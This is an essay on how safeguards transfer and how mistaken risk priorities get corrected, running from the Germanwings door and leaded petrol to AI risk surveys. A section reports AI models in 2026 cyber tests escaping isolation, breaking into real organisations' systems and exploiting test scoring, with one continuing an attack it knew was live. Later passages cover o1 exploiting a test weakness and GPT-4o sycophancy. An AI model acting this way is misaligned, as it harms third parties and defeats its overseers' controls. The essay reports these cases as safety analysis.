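After hijackers seized four American airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that attackers could not force open. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and his first officer, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the aircraft to descend. According to Carrier Management (2016), the captain asked to come back in after more than four minutes, tried four times to reach Lubitz on the intercom, and then struck the door violently. Ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

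The door's designers had considered that the pilots might collapse, so on an Airbus A320 like this one, crew members outside can enter an emergency code that opens the door after a short delay. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so a pilot inside can use a switch to block it. This gives whoever is in the cockpit final control of the door. The lock receives the same signals when a murderous first officer blocks a code entered by the captain as when a loyal pilot blocks one entered by a hijacker.

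The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later acknowledged, in an analysis reported by FlightGlobal, that the risk of someone misusing the lock from inside "was not fully assessed". Such misuse was known to be possible by 2015, because in November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board.

Even so, the French investigators recommended no change to the doors. FlightGlobal reports that they considered attacks from outside the cockpit a greater threat than a pilot's interference. One of them, Arnaud Desjardin, said in West Hawaii Today's *Germanwings crash* that no lock could prevent threats from both sides.

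A rough comparison supports reinforced cockpit doors. The attacks of 11 September killed almost 3,000 people, about twenty times as many as the Germanwings crash, so the doors save lives overall if they prevent one attack on that scale for every nineteen crashes like Germanwings that they make possible. Nobody knows how many attacks the doors have prevented, because a hijacker who gives up in advance leaves no record. Better screening and passengers' greater willingness to fight back may also have stopped some of the same attacks.

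An open door might not have saved the Germanwings flight either. In 1999, the captain of EgyptAir flight 990 returned to the cockpit and tried to pull the plane out of a dive, but it still crashed. US investigators concluded that the relief first officer had caused the dive, though Egypt disputed this. The case for keeping the doors is therefore reasonable, but it rests more on judgement than on a count of lives saved.

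Airlines could keep the door as strong as before and still make it harder for one pilot to lock everyone else out. EASA recommended that they do this by keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. Graham and Wiener call an option that reduces the overall risk, instead of trading one risk for another, a "risk-superior" move. The French investigators did not recommend making the rule compulsory, according to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). The rule creates a countervailing risk by letting another person into the cockpit, but EASA said there was no evidence that this had ever led to an incident.

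### What makes a safeguard transfer

A safeguard that acts on consequences can work even when people have misunderstood the cause. The containment building at Three Mile Island held back radioactive material from an accident that its designers had not anticipated. Masks reduce exposure to viruses that nobody has identified. But such safeguards cover only harms that arrive by the same route, so a mask does not protect against a virus in drinking water.

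Safeguards that can detect anomalies of any kind also help. A test for influenza misses a coronavirus, but doctors who report any unusual cluster of pneumonia may notice either. Before Covid-19, England's public health agency had a protocol for studying the first few hundred cases of any new infection, so officials could learn how it spread and how severe it was without planners having to guess the virus in advance. But detection protects people only if someone can act on it, and in early 2020 the UK could not trace contacts on the scale required.

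Finally, people can sometimes stop a system without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. An airline can ground its planes after an unexplained crash. A lockdown slows any disease that spreads through close contact, although stopping a whole society is extremely expensive. Britain's economy shrank by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Stopping is also much less useful when it is itself dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in mid-air. Someone also has to be able to intervene. The Germanwings cockpit door made a hazard it wasn't designed for worse because it kept the captain from intervening, so designers of any safeguard that locks people out should consider carefully who might need to get in.

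General safeguards are often weaker against a particular hazard than one designed for it. A vaccine usually protects against its own disease much better than a mask does. In the worked example, people who know the true sizes of A and B can reduce the harm to 22.4 with specific safeguards. A general safeguard matches this only if each unit is at least 61 per cent as effective against each hazard as a unit of the specific safeguard is. People who don't know which hazard is larger might split their effort equally, which leaves a harm of 30. A general safeguard then needs to be only half as effective as the specific ones to do as well, and it may also protect against a hazard that nobody has listed.

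## How mistaken priorities are corrected, and when correction comes too late

The argument that attending to the wrong hazards leaves a technology unsafe holds only if nobody corrects the mistake in time. People mostly correct such mistakes through experience. A hazard causes harm, someone notices, investigators find the cause, and designers, operators or lawmakers change what they do. If any of these steps fails, the hazard remains.

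### Learning from air crashes

Commercial aviation is the best-known case of this process working. On 24 June 1975, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed while approaching Kennedy airport in New York in a thunderstorm, killing 113 people. The meteorologist Tetsuya Fujita studied the flight records and concluded that the plane had flown through a microburst, a small, violent column of sinking air that spreads out when it hits the ground. A plane entering one meets a headwind, which adds lift, and seconds later a tailwind, which reduces it. Pilots already feared thunderstorms but did not know about this mechanism. Many meteorologists doubted Fujita until radar detected dozens of microbursts near Chicago in 1978.

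Microbursts brought down two more large airliners in the United States, in 1982 and 1985, before regulators required warning equipment and airlines trained pilots to escape a microburst. A fourth crash, in 1994, was the last of its kind for a US airline. The correction took nearly twenty years, and the four crashes killed about 440 people.

International rules require a country to open an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has a serious accident there, according to *Accident Investigation*, a fact sheet from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may take part. Investigators must send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final one within a year if they can. Their only aim is to prevent another accident, and they do not assign blame or liability, as Uniting Aviation explains in *What are the accident investigation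 provisions in Annex 13*. This gives people less reason to hide their mistakes, and airlines everywhere can learn from one airline's crash.

Flying has become far safer over the same period. In 1968–1977 one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide, and in 2018–2022 one died for every 13.7 million, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. That is a 39-fold improvement, or about 7 per cent a year. Arnold Barnett, who co-wrote the research, mainly measured the trend, but he suggests that it came from a mixture of new technology, better training and the work of regulators and investigators. Nobody can say how much investigation contributed. Access to the lessons is also not enough, because the final reports are public, yet passengers in the countries with the weakest safety records died at 36.5 times the rate in the safest group.

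Even in aviation, people sometimes understand a hazard and leave it uncorrected. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives its account in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The helicopter crew were flying down the Potomac River at night on a published route. They told the controller they could see the jet and would keep clear of it themselves. Because of poor reception and a blocked transmission, they never heard that the jet was circling to another runway or that they should pass behind it. Controllers at the airport routinely relied on pilots to keep clear of other aircraft in this way. Homendy points out that because the practice had worked so often, a busy controller would find it harder to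 notice when it was failing.

Plenty of warnings preceded the crash. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports more than 15,200 incidents since 2021 in which helicopters and airliners near the airport came too close together, including 85 in which they came dangerously close. That is roughly two of the dangerous incidents a month. After a plane came within 200 feet of a helicopter in an earlier incident, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did neither until after the crash, when it closed part of the route. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB named the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on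 recommendations. People had identified the danger and its source years before, so the process failed only at the last step, which was acting on what they had found.

### Reform after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry changed within a few years of the Three Mile Island accident. In December 1979 American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates incident reports, so that a warning like the one from the Davis-Besse plant in 1977 would reach every operator. Regulators required instruments that reliably showed whether a relief valve was open and how close the cooling water was to boiling. They also had utilities rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms such as falling pressure, because operators at Three Mile Island had misdiagnosed the accident and followed the wrong procedure. Plans to protect the public from airborne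 radiation now covered the area within ten miles of each plant, up from about two.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. This suggests that the reforms worked, although utilities already had a reason to prevent shutdowns because they lose money whenever a reactor stops. The lessons did not carry over to every hazard. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse itself found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Regulators had let the plant run several weeks past the date their staff first proposed for an inspection.

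The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 had changed almost nothing, whereas the one at Three Mile Island, which led to much more damage, prompted all these reforms. People may learn most from a survivable failure that is bad enough to force them to pay attention, but they can't count on getting one.

### Seventy years of leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died, and dozens more fell ill. The makers suspended sales while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might still do harm and asked for more research.

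The companies made their factories safer, and such deaths became much rarer. For the next forty years they paid for most of the research into whether the exhaust was harming everyone else. Robert Kehoe, who led much of it, argued that the human body naturally absorbs and excretes lead, and that ordinary exposure was well below the level that poisons people. Part of his evidence came from Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic but still had lead in their bodies. However, they ate from lead-glazed pottery, so their lead levels were not good evidence of what was natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

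The harm from leaded exhaust was much harder to notice than the deaths in the factory. Lead slightly lowered the intelligence of very many children, but no parent or doctor could see the loss of a few IQ points in one child. Almost everyone breathed the exhaust, so researchers had few unexposed people for comparison. Lead also came from paint, pipes and food cans, so the makers could blame those sources instead.

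The correction began largely as a side effect of efforts to reduce smog. American carmakers fitted catalytic converters from 1975 for that purpose, and because lead ruins the converters, new cars needed unleaded petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, the use of lead in petrol fell by about half and the average level in Americans' blood fell by about 37 per cent. These falls provided clear evidence, missing for fifty years, that leaded petrol raised the level of lead in people's blood. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, more than seventy years after they began. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

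The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public or the government noticed. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, later described this as a general problem. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what is wrong with it, and by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. Ignorance only partly explains what happened with lead, though. Henderson knew enough in 1925 to justify independent research, but for decades the people who controlled the research had a financial interest in its results.

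### The conditions for correction

The factory deaths and the harm from exhaust came from the same substance and the same companies, so comparing them helps show what correction requires. Several men in one factory building went mad within days of each other, so people could see the harm and trace its cause, and the companies responded within about two years. The harm from exhaust was neither visible nor easy to trace, and it continued for half a century.

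Correcting priorities in time also requires frequent precursors, smaller events that reveal a hazard before it causes a disaster. Suppose each failure has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a disaster and otherwise ends as a near miss. People then have a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one near miss before the first disaster. If they act only after three near misses, their chance of acting in time is 73 per cent (0.9³), and if they wait for ten, it is 35 per cent. If half of all failures become disasters, people who wait for three near misses have only a one in eight chance of acting in time. People who learn of a hazard only from the first disaster can correct their priorities only if they survive it.

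These conditions make correction possible, but someone still has to make it. At Washington the precursors were frequent, everyone could see the danger in a near miss, and the cause was marked on a map.

Delay matters even when people eventually act. If a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of it happening within n years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Years until people correct the mistake | Chance that the disaster comes first |
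|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Correcting the mistake after two years instead of ten therefore avoids about 30 percentage points of risk. The yearly chance of disaster is unlikely to stay constant for a new technology, because more people use it each year. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and rises by a point each year, the total over ten years is about 43 per cent, close to the figure in the table, but only 3 points of it fall in the first two years. A quick correction then avoids even more risk. A hazard like lead does some harm every day rather than causing a single disaster, so each year of delay adds another year's damage.

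### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people put too much faith in foreseeing dangers, which he called anticipation, and too little in recovering from them, which he called resilience. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, but argues that learning from errors usually makes people safer.

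Wildavsky had set out much of the reasoning days after the accident at Three Mile Island, in a letter to *American Scientist*. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he objects to the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He argues that nobody could meet this demand, because the harms that might occur are endless, and that trying to meet it is dangerous. Each precaution costs money, and small organisations can't afford as many as large ones, so a few large organisations end up running everything in the same way. If something unexpected goes wrong, it goes wrong everywhere at once, and people have already spent the resources they need to recover. Wildavsky preferred to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and to keep several sources of energy, so that no single failure could do too much damage. He would have limited nuclear power if it had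 looked likely to dominate the industry.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* adds that richer societies are safer, so a rule that slows growth may cause deaths that nobody counts. The sociologist James Short (1990), who reviews the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, writes that Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and also know what to do about it. If they have only one of the two, he thinks prevention may do more harm than good.

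Earlier cases provide a lot of evidence for this view. Boeing's engineers tested for the wrong kind of fatigue, and British planners prepared for the wrong pandemic, so more prediction of the same kind might have achieved little. But trial and error failed with leaded petrol, where the trial lasted fifty years. Short objects that Wildavsky assumes companies' short-term interests are compatible with learning from mistakes, which has often proved false. He also points out that many apparently new hazards are old ones that scientists discovered by monitoring people's health, partly because governments chose to look for them. He worries that Wildavsky's emphasis on growth risks "obscuring a more profound problem by preoccupation with a lesser issue", which is close to Turner's idea of a decoy.

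Martin Katzman is more sympathetic in his review of *Searching for Safety* (1988), but concludes that good risk management needs both anticipation and a general ability to recover. He agrees that greater wealth has made people safer on average, but doubts that every further increase still does. Utah, for example, had a much higher life expectancy than wealthier Nevada. He suggests anticipation for familiar technologies that can't cause a catastrophe, and a general ability to recover for unfamiliar ones, whose dangers people can hardly predict.

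That advice doesn't cover unfamiliar technologies that might cause a catastrophe, because trial and error works only if people survive their errors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this objection about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argues that people cannot manage such risks by seeing what happens and limiting the damage, because there would be no second attempt. They have to identify the threat and pay to prevent it before it has ever happened.

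This reply is decisive for any hazard that really is of this kind, but it doesn't help people identify those hazards. Bostrom's own list of possible causes of extinction includes nuclear war, engineered viruses, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. Wildavsky could fairly say that the last of these is what he meant by endless possible harms. People can learn about a catastrophe by trial and error if it has smaller versions that arise in the same way. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the danger from large ones, but he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Without smaller versions to learn from, people have only theory to go on, and they will sometimes spend money on imaginary dangers.

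In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take the value of early failures to an extreme. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would only make her fall from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse. They then suppose that AI is certain to fail badly at some point, that a failure will be worse the more powerful AI has become, and that safety measures postpone the first failure. On these assumptions, safety measures make things worse. They offer the argument as a puzzle and consider several replies, such as that people may learn more from a worse first failure.

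The history of stuck valves gives that reply some support, since people learned more from Three Mile Island than from Davis-Besse. But Cappelen and colleagues count an event as a failure only if it kills at least 10,000 people, which would be a terrible way to learn a lesson, and the FAA's record at Washington shows that people can see many small failures without learning from them. People can also often avoid choosing between a small failure now and a large one later. The containment building at Three Mile Island limited the harm from a serious failure without hiding it, so people could still learn from it.

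### Past fears of new technologies

The unreliability of prediction could be a reason to discount frightening predictions altogether. People have feared many new technologies, the argument goes, and those fears were wrong, so fears about AI are probably wrong too. In a public debate in 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered warnings about AI by recalling that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

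To test this, one has to compare what people feared with the harm that followed.

| Technology | What people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Speed and jolting would suffocate passengers or drive them insane | Neither, but crashes killed many people |
| Overhead electric wires | Electrocution in the street | Electrocution, until cities buried the wires |
| X-rays | Strangers would see through clothes; few people feared injury | Burns and fatal cancers |
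| Nanotechnology | Self-replicating machines would consume living things | Nobody has built one, but some tiny particles harm animals |

Victorian doctors wrote about railway madness in medical journals. This was a false alarm, but anyone in the 1830s who dismissed all fears about trains would have been wrong, because collisions were the real danger. In 1889 about 80 people died at Armagh in Ireland when railway carriages ran backwards down a slope into another train. Within months Parliament required better brakes and signals, which government inspectors had recommended for years.

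People were right to fear electric wires. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks was killed in Manhattan when he touched a wire that should have carried only a low voltage. His body hung in the tangle of wires above a crowd for most of an hour. New York soon began cutting down dangerous wires and forcing companies to put them underground. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, had been telling the public that his competitors' alternating current was too dangerous to use at all. He had a commercial motive, and he was wrong about a ban, since most of the world now runs on alternating current, but the wires were killing people.

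People worried too little about the real harm from X-rays. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the rays in 1895, and newspapers soon speculated about their effect on modesty. Reports of burns appeared within months. Clarence Dally, who worked with X-rays as Edison's assistant, lost both arms to the damage and died of cancer in 1904. Shoe shops were still using X-ray machines to fit children's shoes in the 1950s.

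Nanotechnology, which involves building things on the scale of molecules, is harder to classify. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that might copy themselves out of control and consume the living world, an idea known as "grey goo". Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of such machines first in his rough ranking of sudden causes of extinction. He was less concerned about an accident, because engineers could, for example, make the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering judged self-replicating machines too remote to need regulation and recommended research on the toxicity of very small particles. Four years later, researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation in mice like that caused by asbestos. Particle toxicity became the practical concern. Nobody has built the self-replicating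 machines, so people expected them too soon, but they could still be dangerous if someone did build them.

### What the record of false alarms can show

These cases are too few and too hand-picked to give a rate, and the usual lists of foolish fears have the same fault. Those lists cover fears about technologies that people still use, such as trains, electricity and computers, but technologies that turned out to be dangerous have often disappeared. Airlines stopped carrying passengers in hydrogen airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and nobody now cites airships as a foolish fear. This is survivorship bias. The bias is complete for fears of extinction, because nobody would be left to list one that had come true.

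Lists of false alarms may also include harms that people prevented. Before the year 2000, many computers stored years as two digits, and experts warned that banks and power grids might fail when 99 became 00. Programmers spent years fixing the problem, and very little went wrong. People now often cite this as a panic over nothing, although the fault was real. The precautions were probably excessive in places, since countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. Researchers would have to compare places that took more and fewer precautions in each case before calling it a false alarm.

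*Don't Worry – It Can't Happen*, a blog post, discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article of the same title, in which J. Harrington told readers not to fear a nuclear explosion because the chain reaction in a French experiment with uranium under water had soon died out. The experiment was sound, but engineers later changed the conditions by slowing the neutrons down or using different nuclear material, and the first atomic bombs exploded five years after the article. Some people also feared that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which, as Bostrom says, we now know to be physically impossible.

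Nobody seems to have assembled a systematic dataset of past fears about new technologies. To be useful, it would have to start from a complete list of technologies instead of a list of famous fears. For each technology, it would record what people feared, how they thought the harm would happen, whether the developers agreed, what precautions people took and what happened. Without such a dataset, no one can say whether false alarms have been more common than neglected dangers.

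The argument still has some force as evidence of the base rate, meaning how often such fears come true in general. That rate is a reasonable starting point before looking at the details of a case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one serious fear in fifty has come true, and that fears that came true were ten times as likely as false ones to have the support of many of the technology's own experts. That support would raise the odds of a fear coming true from 1:49 to 10:49, or from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. Either probability is high enough to justify precautions against a disaster that would kill millions.

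Concern about AI has expert support. Cappelen and colleagues cite a survey in which 36 per cent of AI researchers agreed, at least weakly, that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of full nuclear war this century. Railway engineers had no comparable fear about trains. But the biologists who called for a pause in recombinant DNA research were also experts, and their fear was apparently mistaken. Expert support should therefore raise the estimate of the risk from AI, but it does not prove that the concern is justified.

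The past cases are better evidence that people fear the wrong things than that new technologies are safe. The fears about trains, X-rays and nanotechnology were mostly mistaken, but each technology had a different hazard that did damage or required precautions. This record is a reason to doubt any detailed story about how AI will cause a disaster, and also to expect AI to do some harm that few people now worry about.

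## Which AI hazards have been watched and which have caused harm

AI chatbots have been in wide use since the end of 2022, long enough to compare what people feared with some of what has happened. The comparison requires knowing what experts consider most dangerous, what developers and researchers have worked on, and what has gone wrong. Two of the clearest failures so far came from hazards that specialists had named in advance but developers had not guarded against well.

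### What experts rank highest

The most detailed ranking comes from a survey of 272 experts that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The survey ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. It covered 24 risks, but each expert rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

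For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things such as democracy or privacy. The experts first assumed that companies and governments would carry on as they were, without new safeguards against AI risks. These were the five risks they rated most severe:

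| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

"Cyberattacks and weapons" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive, break into computers, help design weapons or spread copies of itself, whether the harm comes from misuse or an accident.

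The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. When they assumed that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10 per cent, but none fell below 5 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures are averages of what experts believe and that nobody has checked them against real frequencies. Small changes in the definitions of harm could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and an average hides that disagreement. People who study AI risks and volunteer for a survey about them may be more worried than other experts. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did.

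A risk can count as catastrophic without killing anyone if it causes $100 billion in losses, so the 21.5 per cent in the table is not a forecast of mass death. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause losses of that size every year. In forecasting tournaments where a catastrophe had to kill 800 million people, the estimates were 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

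Saeri and colleagues tell readers not to combine the figures into a chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, because they did not ask about it and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and were independent, for example, that combined chance would be 85 per cent. But the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, so if the averages are right, it is at least 21.5 per cent.

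The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category that includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, ranked only 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale did not capture. The scale covered ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy, but not mental health.

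### What developers and researchers work on

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

The frameworks of that year focused on a few hazards. OpenAI set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic set them for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and left cyberattacks for further study. Google DeepMind covered all of these and harmful manipulation, and began to consider models that might undermine human control.

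This selection matches the experts' worries about dangerous capabilities and weapons. It leaves out competition and the concentration of power, which developers can't detect by testing a model and may be contributing to. It also leaves out most harm that happens to one user at a time. OpenAI's framework applied only to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers also test for other things, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm, but outside these frameworks.

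Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, looked for work on two hazards they consider neglected: losing skills through relying on AI, and becoming addicted to it. They searched for keywords in the documents seven developers published about their models between 2022 and 2025. Hate speech, illegal content and factual errors came up regularly, and cyberattacks and weapons came up increasingly often. The effects of AI on users' minds came up much less. They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about AI safety and 10 were about cognitive and mental health. Two of the 10 were about addiction, and none was about losing skills.

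A keyword count can miss relevant papers. For example, a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, may be relevant to mental health without using any of the keywords in its abstract. Psychologists and doctors mostly publish elsewhere, and Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves review about a dozen studies of lost skills and dependence. The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort, and a mention in a developer's report doesn't show that anyone reduced the hazard. Chalkidis and Søgaard present their results as a rough baseline. But even if they missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, there would have been only about 100, compared with more than 2,000 on AI safety.

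The count did not include papers on loss of control, so it doesn't measure how much attention catastrophe received overall. The largest groups of papers it did include were about false information and discrimination, which gives little support to the claim that talk of catastrophe crowded out attention to mental health.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several incentives that might explain this pattern, though they say this part relies heavily on their own perception. Laws require developers to deal with discrimination and illegal content. Customers want an accurate and inoffensive product, but developers lose traffic if their chatbot advises people to log off. Reviewers can recognise hate speech in a single message, but dependence is harder to spot because it develops over many conversations. Researchers like problems they can make quick progress on, and academics tend to follow the leading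 companies. Harm such as dependence is easy to neglect because it is hard to see in any one person, as was the case with exhaust from leaded petrol.

### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Neither break-in was part of the task. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, later concluded that the models seemed mainly to be working out how the test was scored.

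OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would independently assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI published its own account in August.

The disclosure also led Anthropic to check its own records. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes its finding that in six out of 141,006 test runs, a model had got into the systems of a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and four of them affected the same one. The earliest incident was in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in each case the model was supposed to attack a practice target, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped run the tests had left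 the test environment connected to the internet.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate among runs connected to the internet would be more informative and probably higher, because a model could only break into a real organisation during a connected run, and presumably most runs were not connected.

CyberScoop reports that the three Anthropic models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live but continued the attack. Mythos 5 noticed that it seemed to be on the open internet, then took a 2026 system date as proof that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

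Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations and told the affected organisations, two of which had not noticed anything. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Anthropic later tested two newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. They took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at what Anthropic called "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done with a real target. Anthropic also points out that its products have safeguards that these tests lacked.

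These hazards were already known. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that an earlier model, o1, had used a weakness in the test system to get the answer to a security puzzle that was broken. It did not reach anyone else's computers, but the incident was a precursor of what happened in 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set thresholds for cyberattacks, but listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as areas for research, without thresholds. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) described specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but in a way that nobody intended, and warned that accidents happen even when developers mean well.

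The intrusions are therefore best described as a hazard that people had identified but guarded against inadequately. OpenAI's controls failed, and Anthropic's test lacked isolation because of a mistake about how the test was set up.

The frameworks were also partly wrong about the mechanism. They treated cyberattacks mainly as something criminals or governments would do with a model's help, but here the danger came from the model during a test that its own developer had ordered. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in tests, and concluded that dangerous capabilities might go undetected as a result. They were right about the behaviour, but in July it also led to real break-ins.

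The tests were a safeguard that created a new risk. Developers test a model before release because they don't yet know what it can do, as Anthropic explained on its website, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. They may have to reduce the model's usual protections to find out how dangerous it could be. The risk this creates is a good reason to isolate the tests more securely but not to stop them, since an untested model with the same abilities would be more dangerous once the public had it.

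The Delphi experts had put dangerous capabilities at the top of their list several months earlier. The intrusions are only modest evidence that this ranking was right, because the category is so broad that almost any serious accident with a capable model would fit into it.

### Chatbots and users' mental health

In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, parents in California sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had spent months talking to ChatGPT. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November, four of them over suicides. The families allege that the chatbots encouraged dependence or despair. OpenAI denied responsibility for the California death, and Character.AI agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026.

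A family's allegations in a lawsuit can't establish how common such harm is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

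These numbers are large, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are at risk. Talking to a chatbot may help some of them. To find out whether chatbots do more harm than good, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use them.

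Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study that comes closer to this. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. The people who used it most were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may use chatbots more. In another study, users of an AI friendship app said that it made them feel less lonely and that it could be addictive. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from one-off surveys in which people describe themselves, and that nobody has good data on how widespread the problem is.

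People had named this hazard long before the lawsuits. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, his simple chatbot. A well-known classification of language model risks, published before ChatGPT was released, included harm from interacting with the models. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, the model that many of the later complaints were about.

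Sycophancy was another hazard that had been named but lacked adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company admitted that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release, although some of its testers had felt that something was slightly off. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

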